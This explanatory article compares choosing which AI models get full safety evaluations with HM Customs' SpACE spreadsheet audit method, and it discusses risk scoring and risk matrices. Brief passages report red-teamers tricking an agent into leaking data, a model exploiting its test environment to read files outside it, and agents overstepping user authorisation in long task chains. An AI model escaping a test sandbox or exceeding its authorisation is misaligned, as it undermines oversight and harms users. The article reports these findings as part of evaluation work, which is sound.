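# Choosing which deployed AI models get a full evaluation: risk scoring and the SpACE method for spreadsheets

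## Why only some spreadsheets and AI models are fully inspected

Triage means using information that is quick to gather to decide which items get a full inspection, as nurses do with patients and auditors have long done with accounts. Companies and governments now do it with artificial intelligence (AI) models, because thoroughly testing one model can take weeks of expert work and developers release models faster than testers can evaluate them. HM Customs and Excise, the former UK authority for VAT and duties, had the same problem with the spreadsheets businesses used to calculate their tax. Its officers developed SpACE, which is both a piece of spreadsheet audit software and the audit method around it. The software drew on years of research into miscalculated VAT returns, according to *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (2007).

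Butler, writing from inside Customs in *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008), explained that no audit budget could cover a code inspection of every spreadsheet, in which the auditor checks the formulas in detail and, where needed, the data. Errors are so common that auditors are tempted to inspect every spreadsheet anyway, so they have to judge beforehand how much an error would cost and how likely one is. In *Spreadsheet Risk* (2007), Price wrote that staff at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which absorbed Customs, met thousands of spreadsheets and could examine only a small proportion in depth. Training every employee would not have made it possible to examine them all, since a single audit could take up to a week.

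Choosing carefully which items to inspect is better than choosing at random only if some could cause far more harm than others. In spreadsheets, the harm is very uneven. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited working spreadsheets from five organisations. At one consulting firm, every spreadsheet they audited had errors, but in three of them no error had a measurable effect on the results. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) reports that developers confirmed 117 errors across the study's 25 spreadsheets, of which 47 changed no result and the largest had an impact of 100 million US dollars.

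Dangerous abilities vary between AI models too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how three models from one family did on a test that required them to write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. The largest model, Astra, succeeded on 31.5% of the challenges, the smaller Sol on 5.5% at best, and the smallest, Luna, on none.

### Spreadsheet errors and the tax authority

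*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) divides errors into two types. A quantitative error makes at least one bottom-line figure wrong, while a qualitative error is a design weakness that has done no damage yet but may do so when someone changes the sheet. Quantitative errors can be mechanical errors, such as a slip that points a formula to the wrong cell; logic errors, where the developer has the wrong calculation in mind; or omissions, where the developer leaves out something that belongs in the model, such as a branch office's sales in a VAT spreadsheet.

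Panko estimates that even carefully developed spreadsheets have errors in 1% or more of all formula cells, as quoted in *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (Shubbak and Thorne, 2015). Other measurements fall above and below 1%. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, the average was 3.9% of cells, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016). *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a study that found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. Customs' own audits found only 0.38%, though Panko thought their method probably missed more than half of the errors. The rates are also hard to compare. According to *Correctness is not enough* (2008), researchers may divide by all cells, by formula cells or by unique formulas, so a formula copied down a column may be counted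 many times or only once.

Even a low error rate per formula can make an error somewhere in the spreadsheet very likely. If a share *p* of unique formulas is wrong, and errors fall independently, a spreadsheet with *n* unique formulas contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Correctness is not enough* describes recently reviewed spreadsheets with between 35 and 350 unique formulas each. At an error rate of 1%, the smallest of these has a 30% chance of containing an error and the largest has a 97% chance. At 0.38%, the largest still has a 74% chance. This is consistent with field inspections, where Panko counted errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets that had been examined intensively, usually for several days each. That sample may be skewed, since people tend to request inspections of spreadsheets that they already distrust or that matter most to them.

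Nearly every large spreadsheet contains an error, so the presence of one is a poor basis for choosing what to inspect. An auditor needs to know whether an error is likely to change a figure that matters. For a tax authority, that figure is the tax due. Price wrote that HMRC generally acted on a taxpayer's spreadsheet only when the tax figure was wrong.

Taxpayers' spreadsheets often contained errors and handled large sums. *Is this spreadsheet a tax evader?* (Butler, 2000) reports that customs officers had audited them since 1985, and that six of the first seven audited in the campaign that began in July 1999 contained errors large enough to require more tax. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited in *Investigating the use of Software Agents to Reduce The Risk of Undetected Errors in Strategic Spreadsheet Applications* (2008), found significant tax errors in 92% of the financial models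 that dealt with tax. In the first half of 2003, specialist staff audited 321 workbooks through which £7.47 billion of tax flowed, about £23 million each. Employees without programming training had usually written such files, and hardly anyone had tested them. The files also tended to come at the end of the accounting chain, where, Butler warned, one error can undo the controls in every system that feeds data into the spreadsheet.

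### What a full evaluation of an AI model contains

A full evaluation is the most thorough testing an organization applies to an AI model, and is the counterpart of a spreadsheet's code inspection. Developers publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long and covers seven areas, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the models' honesty, and their possible welfare.

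Much of the work of evaluating an AI model consists of automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore spend effort drawing out abilities by testing versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, giving the model tools, and letting it work for longer. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The length of cyber task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14, so a tester with the smaller budget would have badly underrated them.

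Other parts of the evaluation need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model or try to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI's testers impersonated coworkers and online marketplaces to trick an agent into leaking data. In human uplift trials, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two such trials in biology, along with expert red-teaming and further tests with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Outside testers also look for what the developer overlooked. One of them saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

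Many models never get a full evaluation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers' flagship models in late 2025 and found no mention of cyberattack testing for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### What it costs

Public figures cover only part of the cost of a full evaluation. Automated testing is the easiest part to price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, or about $4,400 per model. Because models can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a credible result needs repeated runs, and running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. These benchmarks tested general ability and didn't require paying red-teamers or trial participants. Harder tests also cost more to build. In Axios's *The people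 testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluation firm said that for a tougher hacking benchmark it would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new abilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Time is even scarcer. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get far less. AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can reuse existing methods and catch obvious problems, but they can seldom design new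 tests or repeat failed ones. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had only days instead of the weeks they used to get.

Evaluators can nearly make simple question-and-answer benchmarks small enough to run on every model. Researchers have cut the computing these benchmarks need by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept almost the same ranking of models. For agents, which work through many steps on a task, Hugging Face reports a saving of only 2 to 3.5 times. A test that keeps the ranking intact may still miss the rare and dangerous behaviour that a safety evaluation is meant to find.

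### Why there are so many models to choose among

One product name can cover several things that might each need testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 22 it had added results for two smaller versions, Sol and Luna, to the system card, and a week later it added "dots", always-on personal agents that run on Astra. Anthropic sells one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) both as Fable 5.1, for the public, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. The same model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Updates also come quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, 2026, and the one for Claude Opus 5 followed on July 24, less than six weeks before the card for Fable 5.1.

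Customers multiply the count further when they fine-tune a model, or continue training it on their own data. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, and some developers offer it as a paid service. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that the original model did not show, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to fine-tune models too. A good evaluation of the original model is therefore weak evidence about its fine-tuned versions.

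For many purposes, it is reasonable to treat a tested model as already tested when it goes into a new product. OpenAI carried Astra's biology and cyber ratings over to dots unchanged, but it ran new tests for the long chains of tasks that the agents work through, in which permissions shift. When its testers raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for overstepping the user's authorisation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but a test of single tasks would not have shown the increase.

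### The terms of triage and its two mistakes

A town might have 1,000 commercial kitchens and a food inspector with time for only 100 full visits a year. *Likelihood* is the chance that a kitchen has a fault that would make customers ill. *Impact* is how much harm the fault would do, which is greater in a hospital kitchen than at a coffee stall. The inspector might telephone first to ask whether the kitchen handles raw meat or fish, and stop if it doesn't. That call is a *gate*, a point at which the assessor either stops or goes on to a more demanding check. Alternatively, the town could put all hospital and school kitchens into one *tier*, a class whose members all get the same depth of inspection. If the inspector finds a serious fault on 20 of the 100 visits, the *hit rate* is 20%.

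SpACE is a series of gates. AI developers and regulators mostly sort models into tiers, but they sometimes use gates too. For example, OpenAI skipped its most advanced biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below an older model on every easier test.

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 kitchens have a serious fault and that a visit always finds it. The inspector has visited 20 of these and 80 harmless kitchens, leaving 40 dangerous ones unvisited. The visits to harmless kitchens are on record, and the owners may well complain about the disruption. Nobody learns about the 40 dangerous kitchens unless someone falls ill and a doctor traces the cause. An inspector under pressure to improve the hit rate could visit only the ten worst-looking kitchens and find faults in eight. That would raise the hit rate from 20% to 80%, but it would also raise the number of dangerous kitchens left unvisited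 from 40 to 52.

HMRC's records had the same gap. Price surveyed staff about the audits they had performed, but not about the spreadsheets that auditors had decided to leave alone. On average, 14% of the audits produced additional tax in 2003–2005. Managers could see the other 86% and question whether the time was well spent, although those audits gave some assurance that the tax was right. Experience doesn't fill the gap either because, as Panko argues, people remember the errors they fix but don't know how many remain. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the developers had made one.

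A public incident may reveal a harmful AI model that triage passed over, but a model that gives bad advice or helps a careful criminal may go unnoticed. A random check can help find such cases. It is a full inspection of items chosen at random from those that triage passed over. If the inspector chose 45 of the 900 unvisited kitchens at random, about two would be dangerous, which suggests roughly 40 among all 900. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few finds, and most of the 45 visits would seem wasted.

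## How SpACE selects spreadsheets for inspection

Butler presented the Customs method at a conference on spreadsheet risk in 2000. O'Beirne (2013), in *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire*, called it one of the first published frameworks for auditing spreadsheets. The method has four steps. The officer works out what an error could cost, judges how likely one is, opens the file to measure its size and find its risky parts, and then decides whether the money at stake justifies the hours a code inspection would take.

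Officers use their judgement at each gate rather than calculating a score. They gather some figures, such as the tax at stake and the number of formulas, but Butler gave no formula for combining them and no threshold above which an officer must continue. Numerical scores came with later tools such as Risk Calculator, an Excel add-in by Shubbak and Thorne that rates spreadsheets on their importance, use and complexity.

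Suppose a food wholesaler with eight depots works out its VAT in an Excel workbook. A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid on its purchases, and pays the difference to the tax authority. In 2000 the standard rate was 17.5%. Most food was zero-rated, but sweets, crisps and soft drinks carried the full rate, so the workbook has to sort each depot's sales by product before it calculates the tax. An assistant accountant built it for six depots and added two more when the company grew.

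### What an error could cost

In Butler's account, an auditor begins with the money or other resources the spreadsheet handles, the regulatory consequences of an error, and the damage an error could do to the organisation's public image and its shareholders' confidence. For a tax officer, the money matters most, and according to Price, HMRC started by asking how much tax revenue was at risk.

A template repeats its errors every time someone fills it in, so Butler told auditors to count the money over a year or some other convenient period. The wholesaler sells £24 million of standard-rated goods a quarter, on which it charges £4.2 million of VAT. It uses the same workbook every quarter, so £16.8 million of tax passes through the workbook each year. If errors understated the tax by 1%, the authority would lose £168,000 a year, so the officer continues. For a corner shop that charges £5,000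 of VAT a quarter, the same 1% would come to £200 a year, and the officer would stop.

SpACE considers impact first, partly because it is quick to find out. A tax authority already holds the business's returns, whereas judging the likelihood of error means interviewing people and reading their paperwork. Impact also distinguishes spreadsheets better, since almost all large ones contain errors but the sums at stake vary enormously.

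The order of the questions makes a big difference to the officer's workload. Suppose the officer has 100 spreadsheets, the impact question takes ten minutes per spreadsheet and rules out 60%, and the likelihood questions take two hours per spreadsheet and rule out 25%. If impact and likelihood are unrelated, 30 spreadsheets will remain in either order, but the work takes about 97 hours starting with impact and about 213 starting with likelihood. Opening the files takes even longer and requires the business to hand them over, so the officer does that later.

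One drawback is that officers learn nothing about how error-prone the small spreadsheets are. If a thousand corner shops downloaded the same faulty template, the total loss could be large, but an officer would stop at the impact question every time.

### How likely an error is

Butler's questions about likelihood cover seven subjects. The officer answers them still without opening the file, by talking to the business and reading its documents, perhaps with a printout for the questions about layout.

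| Subject | What the officer asks | What the officer learns about the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Does the business have an adequate policy on developing, testing and using spreadsheets, and does it enforce it? | It has no policy. |
| Domain knowledge | How complex are the tax issues? Does the developer understand them and have a clear written explanation? | The product rules are intricate. The accountant knows them well but works from memory. |
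| Specification | Is there a complete statement of the inputs, processes and results, and has the user agreed to it? | Nobody wrote one. |
| Testing | Did anyone test the spreadsheet thoroughly before use, and again after each material change? | The accountant checked the first return against the old ledger but tested nothing after adding two depots. |
| Documentation | Do written notes explain the purpose, assumptions, tax rates, changes and correct use? | There is a neat 12-page guide. |
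| Complexity | Is the layout logical, and can a person follow the arithmetic? | Mostly yes. |
| Data control | What ensures that all the right data go in, accurately and on time, and nothing else does? | Depots email their figures and the accountant types them in. |

Some of these weaknesses make errors both more likely and harder to detect. A developer who only half understands the tax rules is more likely to get a calculation wrong or leave something out, and is also less likely to notice that the result looks odd. Without a specification, errors are more likely and the officer has nothing to check the results against. The most reassuring answer is that the spreadsheet was tested well. Butler thought errors unlikely if a spreadsheet had given sensible answers with simple numbers, the predicted results with realistic data, and the expected results when the business ran it alongside its previous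 system.

For the questions about the organisation, Butler later borrowed a scale from CobiT, a general framework for controlling company IT. *Applying the CobiT Control Framework to Spreadsheet Developments* (Butler, 2008) describes six levels of practice. At level 0, untrained staff build spreadsheets without testing them, and the risk of error in important ones is extremely high. At level 3, the organisation has written procedures but staff often skip steps, and the risk is medium. At level 5, the risk is very low. The levels apply to the organisation, not to individual spreadsheets, and Butler described the risk only in words.

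Butler warned that the mere existence of documentation can give auditors "a false sense of security", and that they must judge its quality, because good practice is very rare. The wholesaler's guide covers only six depots, and it states that every worksheet takes the VAT rate from a single cell, which may no longer be true. An officer who noted that the guide existed but didn't read it would lower the estimate of likelihood and miss the questions it raises about the two newer depots.

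It is less clear how well the answers predict errors. Panko pointed out that nobody had shown by experiment that the usual recommendations for good development reduce errors. In an unpublished study, he found almost no difference in error rates between spreadsheets with a separate section for inputs and those without one. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes a more encouraging experiment by Kruck. Students given advice on planning, simpler formulas or testing averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 errors, compared with 6.4 in a control group. An expert then rated the spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from outputs. The best-rated averaged 4 errors and the worst-rated averaged 24. A messy layout may cause errors or may just be a sign of a careless developer, but either would be a reason to inspect the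 spreadsheet more closely.

The wholesaler has a competent accountant and a workbook with a sensible layout, but it has no specification, didn't retest the workbook after a major change, and doesn't check the typed figures, so the officer asks for the file.

### Opening the file

This is where the SpACE software comes in. Price gives the full name as Spreadsheet Audit & Compliance Examination, while Nixon and O'Hara (2010), in *Spreadsheet Auditing Software*, give it as Spreadsheet Auditing for Customs and Excise. Both names refer to the same Excel add-in. It can search for suspicious cells, lay a coloured map over a worksheet to show where formulas and numbers sit, and pick out the formulas that differ from their neighbours. It works on a copy of the file, so that nobody can accuse it of altering the taxpayer's original. That was a legal requirement, according to *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!*

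Customs designed some of the checks to catch cheating. Panko gives the example of a taxpayer who turns a number into a text label and aligns it to the right. The label still looks like a number, but Excel leaves it out of the column total.

The officer uses the software to count the worksheets, formulas, numbers, labels and links. Most formulas are copies, so the total number of formulas can make the task look much larger than it is. Butler therefore counted two kinds separately: original formulas, which the developer has copied elsewhere in the worksheet, and unique formulas, which appear only once. Links also need attention, because data can go missing or change between sheets or files.

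The wholesaler's workbook has ten worksheets: one for each of the eight depots, a summary, and a list of VAT rates. Each depot's sheet has 30 rows of product groups with eight calculated columns, plus ten totals, which makes 250 formulas. The summary has another 40, so the workbook has 2,040. But each depot's sheet has only eight original formulas and ten unique ones, and the depot sheets are supposed to be identical. The officer can read 58 formulas, 18 on one depot's sheet and 40 on the summary, and then have the software compare the other seven depot sheets with the one already checked.

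The officer also looks for settings that make errors more likely or harder to see. If someone has switched Excel to manual recalculation, the totals may be out of date. Hidden rows or sheets may contain figures that affect the result. The developer may also have used macros or advanced features such as pivot tables incorrectly.

The wholesaler's workbook recalculates automatically and has nothing hidden, but none of its cells is protected, so anyone can type a number over a formula. Panko calls this kind of overwriting hardwiring and cites a survey that found it in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Hardwiring is especially dangerous in a quarterly template because the typed number, though usually correct when entered, is usually wrong the next time someone uses the file.

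### Whether the inspection is worth the hours

According to *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), a Customs auditor could stop if errors seemed unlikely, if their impact seemed low, or if a full audit would take too many resources. But a file with more unique formulas takes longer to inspect and is also more likely to contain an error, so an officer who avoided long inspections would skip some of the riskiest files. Butler dealt with this by asking whether the money at risk and the chance of an error justified the time, rather than setting a fixed limit on hours.

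It is difficult to estimate how long an audit will take. O'Beirne cautioned that audit software is not much use for predicting what an audit will cost. When Powell and colleagues timed audits of 50 working spreadsheets, the number of worksheets correlated more strongly with the time taken than any other measure they had. Price's figures for 2003–2005 imply about 1.2 hours per worksheet, including reporting. They also imply that the average audit, which took 32 hours, covered about five workbooks.

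At that rate, the wholesaler's ten worksheets would take about 12 hours. The officer adds four more for tracing typed figures back to the depots' emails, which makes roughly two working days. The officer decides to inspect the workbook because £16.8 million of tax passes through it each year and nobody has tested it since it grew.

Price noted that some spreadsheets are really stock or accounting records, which officers could examine better with software made for searching large datasets than with SpACE.

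### What the code inspection looks for

The inspector first identifies the chain of cells that leads from the inputs to the final result, and uses the software to follow it and check the key formulas. Next, the inspector checks the original formulas and whether their copies are correct. According to the literature review by Powell and colleagues, the inspector finally checks 14 types of high-risk cell.

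Butler's paper explains why many of these cells are risky. A formula that multiplies by 17.5%, instead of referring to a cell that holds the VAT rate, will be wrong as soon as the rate changes. An absolute reference keeps pointing to the same cell when its formula is copied, even if the copy should point to another. If no other cell uses a formula's result, and it isn't the final answer, the developer may have left it out of a total. Adding up numbers typed inside a single cell leaves no trail for an auditor to follow. Formulas that depend on blank cells, hidden cells or numbers stored as text also need checking, as do breaks in a pattern of copied formulas and functions that people often misuse, such as the one for net present value.

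Correct formulas still give the wrong tax if the data are wrong. If the business has weak controls over its data, as the wholesaler does, the inspector also checks the numbers. Some may be inaccurate, and others may not be used by any formula.

The first depot's sheet is sound. The software compares it with the others and flags one cell on the seventh depot's sheet, where someone has typed £30,000 over the formula for VAT on soft drinks. The depot sold £240,000 of soft drinks that quarter, so the tax should have been £42,000, and the business has underpaid by £12,000. On the eighth depot's sheet, the formulas multiply by 17.5% instead of looking up the rate as the guide says they do. The tax is correct for now. Following the practice Price described, the officer reports both problems but demands money only for the first.

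Tracing a chain of cells works well on a VAT return because everything leads to one figure. Powell and colleagues tried this on spreadsheets from many kinds of organisation but gave it up because they often found hundreds of outputs and no single chain. They noted that Customs had designed its procedure only for small businesses' tax returns.

Customs also used a single inspector with software instead of a team. A team finds more errors than one person, but Panko thought the choice reasonable for a tax authority, which had to weigh the cost of each audit against the extra tax it might bring in.

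### What the software could detect

Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a spreadsheet loosely based on a retailer's turnover report and tried five audit tools on it. For each error, a tool earned three points if it exposed the error with minimal help from the user, two if it gave a strong hint, one if it suggested that something was wrong without identifying the cell, and none if it gave no clue.

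SpACE scored 43 of the 51 possible points (84%), compared with 80% for the commercial tool Spreadsheet Detective and 47% for Excel's built-in functions. SpACE easily exposed numbers typed over formulas, unprotected cells, a total that wrongly included subtotals, and percentages that someone had added or averaged. The user had to investigate further to find sums over the wrong cells and formulas that referred to the wrong column. SpACE was the only tool that gave some help with every error, including a row missing from all the worksheets.

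The 84% includes partial credit for hints, so it is not a detection rate. SpACE fully exposed 9 of the 17 errors, while Spreadsheet Detective exposed 12. The tools were also tested under different conditions. The researchers couldn't get a copy of SpACE without attending a training course, so Butler operated it while one of them watched and awarded the points. Butler was an experienced user but didn't know where the errors were. The researcher who tried the other tools was new to them but had designed the spreadsheet, so he or she knew what to look for. Nixon and O'Hara acknowledged that their scoring was partly subjective, so a two-point gap between the leading tools is weak evidence that one is better.

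No tool of this kind can check whether the developer understood the tax rules. If the wholesaler's accountant had listed a fizzy drink among the zero-rated foods, the tax could be wrong even if every formula was correct. O'Beirne thought that audit software is excellent at raising questions, but that deciding what to do about them takes skill and judgement.

### SpACELite

According to Butler, Customs developed the method and its software for general tax inspectors. But by 2007, Price was describing SpACE as a tool for specially trained staff, mostly computer auditors, data handlers or internal auditors. To understand SpACE's output, users needed to know Excel better than most employees did, and HMRC couldn't afford to train everybody. Most of the people who came across taxpayers' spreadsheets therefore had no good way to assess them.

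HMRC's answer was SpACELite, a simpler version that it piloted with ordinary staff. An occasional user could assess a spreadsheet's risk, run a limited range of checks, and pass riskier files to specialists with the full SpACE. The specialists could then focus on large and complicated spreadsheets. For example, an officer on a routine visit to the wholesaler could have run some first checks on the workbook and then referred it. This arrangement depends on ordinary staff recognising which files to refer, because specialists never see the rest.

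Price called the pilot very successful and wrote that it had brought in extra revenue and taught staff more about Excel, but gave no figures, so it is unclear how often staff kept a file that a specialist would have wanted to see. The pilot also made people at HMRC worry about their own spreadsheets. In six months, colleagues asked Price to examine more of these than in the previous three years. HMRC held these internal spreadsheets to a stricter standard than taxpayers' files and reported every weakness, because managers often used them to make important decisions. Price hoped that staff would eventually test all new internal spreadsheets with SpACELite before using them.

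## Turning likelihood and impact into a score

An officer can apply the last gate in Butler's method with a short calculation, using rough figures for the money at risk, the chance of an error and the cost of an inspection. Software can repeat the calculation for thousands of files.

### When an inspection pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a spreadsheet contains a consequential error, and *L* the loss if nobody finds it. Without an inspection, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, which is the average loss over many such spreadsheets. An inspection finds the error with probability *d*, the detection rate, so it reduces the expected loss to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). The difference is the average saving, and the inspection is worth doing if the saving exceeds its cost, *c*:

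*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose an inspection costs £4,000 and finds half of all errors, roughly the rate Butler cited for an inspector working alone. Three spreadsheets then compare as follows.

| Spreadsheet | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | Average saving | Worth £4,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £2,500 | No |
| B | 0.02 | £1,000,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | £100,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | Yes |

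File A is the most likely to contain an error, but it is the only one the officer should not inspect. If officers inspected 100 files of each kind, they would find errors in about 25 of the As, ten of the Cs and one of the Bs. Inspecting the Bs would cost £400,000 and save £1 million on average, even though nearly all of those inspections would find nothing.

If there isn't enough time for every worthwhile inspection, the officer should start with the files that offer the largest saving per pound spent. If C took half as long to inspect as B, C would come first.

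The rule treats all pounds as equal, so B and C tie. That suits a tax authority, which can average its losses over thousands of taxpayers. A small company that a £1 million loss would bankrupt should inspect B first. The rule also assumes that whoever finds an error can prevent or recover the whole loss.

*L* is usually much smaller than the amount of money in the file, because most errors distort only part of a result. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* gives a percentage effect for the 66 errors where the researchers could calculate one. Of these, 47 changed the affected figure by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%.

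*p* is even harder to estimate. The formula in *Correctness is not enough* doesn't give *p*, because the formula also counts harmless errors. A small misjudgement of *p* can also reverse the decision. B is worth inspecting if *p* is above 0.8%, but few people could tell after talking to an accountant for an hour whether *p* is 2% or 0.5%.

### Replacing amounts with ranks

Many organisations avoid such estimates by using a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Each band has a rank, and the assessor combines the two ranks into a risk score by multiplying them, adding them or taking the higher one. For example, a three-by-three matrix might rank a likelihood below 5% as low (1), between 5% and 30% as medium (2), and above 30% as high (3), with boundaries for impact at £30,000 and £300,000.

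| Spreadsheet | Expected loss | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Multiplied | Added | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £5,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | £20,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | £20,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All three methods produce the wrong order. Multiplying gives A and B the same score, although B's expected loss is four times A's, and ranks C above both. Adding gives A, B and C the same score, and taking the maximum ranks C last.

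Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that ranks only put things in order, like places in a race, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning. B's impact rank is three times A's, but its potential loss is 100 times as large. Engineers still do this arithmetic. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product, they multiply ranks from 1 to 10, and in the standard method for assessing hazards in cars, they add ranks.

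Adding is easier to defend if each step up either scale multiplies the underlying amount by the same factor, such as ten. Adding ranks is then equivalent to multiplying the amounts, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The steps between B and C fit this pattern. C is ten times as likely to contain an error and would lose a tenth as much, so adding correctly ties them. Adding fails for A, which is only two and a half times as likely as C to contain an error but has a tenth of C's potential loss.

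The maximum is a poor way to combine likelihood with impact, because a disaster that almost never happens would always get the top score. It makes more sense for combining ratings of separate dangers, any one of which is reason enough to look closely. If a spreadsheet handles little money but controls the dosage of a drug, averaging its financial and safety ratings could hide the danger to patients. NVIDIA uses the maximum of separate danger ratings when it rates its AI models.

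Failure mode and effects analysis also ranks faults by how easily someone would detect them, and easy detection lowers a fault's priority. In the inspection rule, a higher detection rate makes an inspection more worthwhile. The two are compatible because they refer to different checks. *p* is lower if the business's own routine checks would catch an error, while *d* is the chance that the inspector catches an error those checks missed.

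### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that badly chosen bands are not the only cause of these problems. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often fall into the same cell, which Cox called range compression, and a smaller risk sometimes gets a higher rating than a larger one.

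Krisper gives an example of such a reversal from Cox and colleagues, who based it on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the top frequency rating, but each ten-pound spill is more severe, so the second leak gets the higher overall rating. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

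Cox's most serious charge was that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that they add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A two-by-two matrix splits each scale at 0.5 and rates a hazard as medium if one factor is high, and as low if neither is. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, and its risk is 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its risk is about 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so choosing at random would work better than following the matrix.

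The ratings also depend on who gives them. Cox pointed out that two people may give the same risk opposite ratings, because categorizing an uncertain consequence takes judgement. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, which leaves the scale with little more than two levels in practice.

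Cox also argued that the categories are a poor basis for allocating resources. This applies to triage, because a matrix cell doesn't show how much an inspection would cost or how likely it is to succeed.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much this matters with real hazards. They used Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The rarer infections were usually more severe, with a correlation of −0.81, which is the pattern Cox had warned about. The calculated risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, a clear case of range compression. But no infection in a higher category had a smaller risk than one in a lower category. They produced a reversal only after adding four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should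 keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. This is only mild reassurance, because none of the real infections reached the top two categories and the severity figures were rough judgements.

Others have tried to improve the matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues noted in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) that most criticism had been mathematical and that few researchers had tested how people use matrices. In their two experiments with 2,699 people, a matrix didn't always help people understand flood risks better than plain text did. People understood the matrix better when the researchers labelled its levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because these labels showed how steeply the risk rises.

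In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology describe a framework in which forecasters derive each warning level from the forecast probabilities and can evaluate the warnings afterwards. Weather services can check their warnings more easily than auditors can, because everyone can see whether a storm occurred.

Krisper would abandon matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each quantity and run simulations to see how large the losses could be. If *p* for spreadsheet B is between 0.5% and 5%, the expected loss is between £5,000 and £50,000. The officer can then see that the decision depends on a better estimate of *p*. A matrix would hide that uncertainty by ranking the likelihood as low.

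It is unclear whether spreadsheets have the negative correlation that makes matrices most misleading. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* reports the researchers' impression that a spreadsheet's importance and quality were unrelated. A medical practice's rota was almost perfect, though mistakes in it would have done little harm, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars of tax were error-prone. Range compression is a more certain problem, since the sums in spreadsheets vary widely.

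### The Risk Calculator

Shubbak and Thorne modelled the Risk Calculator's score on a university grade-point average. Each spreadsheet gets a percentage mark on each of 14 measures, and the score is the weighted average of those marks.

| Factor | Weight | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 15 | Money (5), role in decisions (5), safety or security (5) |
| Complexity | 15 | Formulas (3), macros (3), cells (2), use of the Solver optimisation tool (2), nested IF statements (2), named variables (1), IF statements (1), charts (1) |
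| Use | 8 | Frequency (3), number of users (3), sharing outside the organisation (2) |

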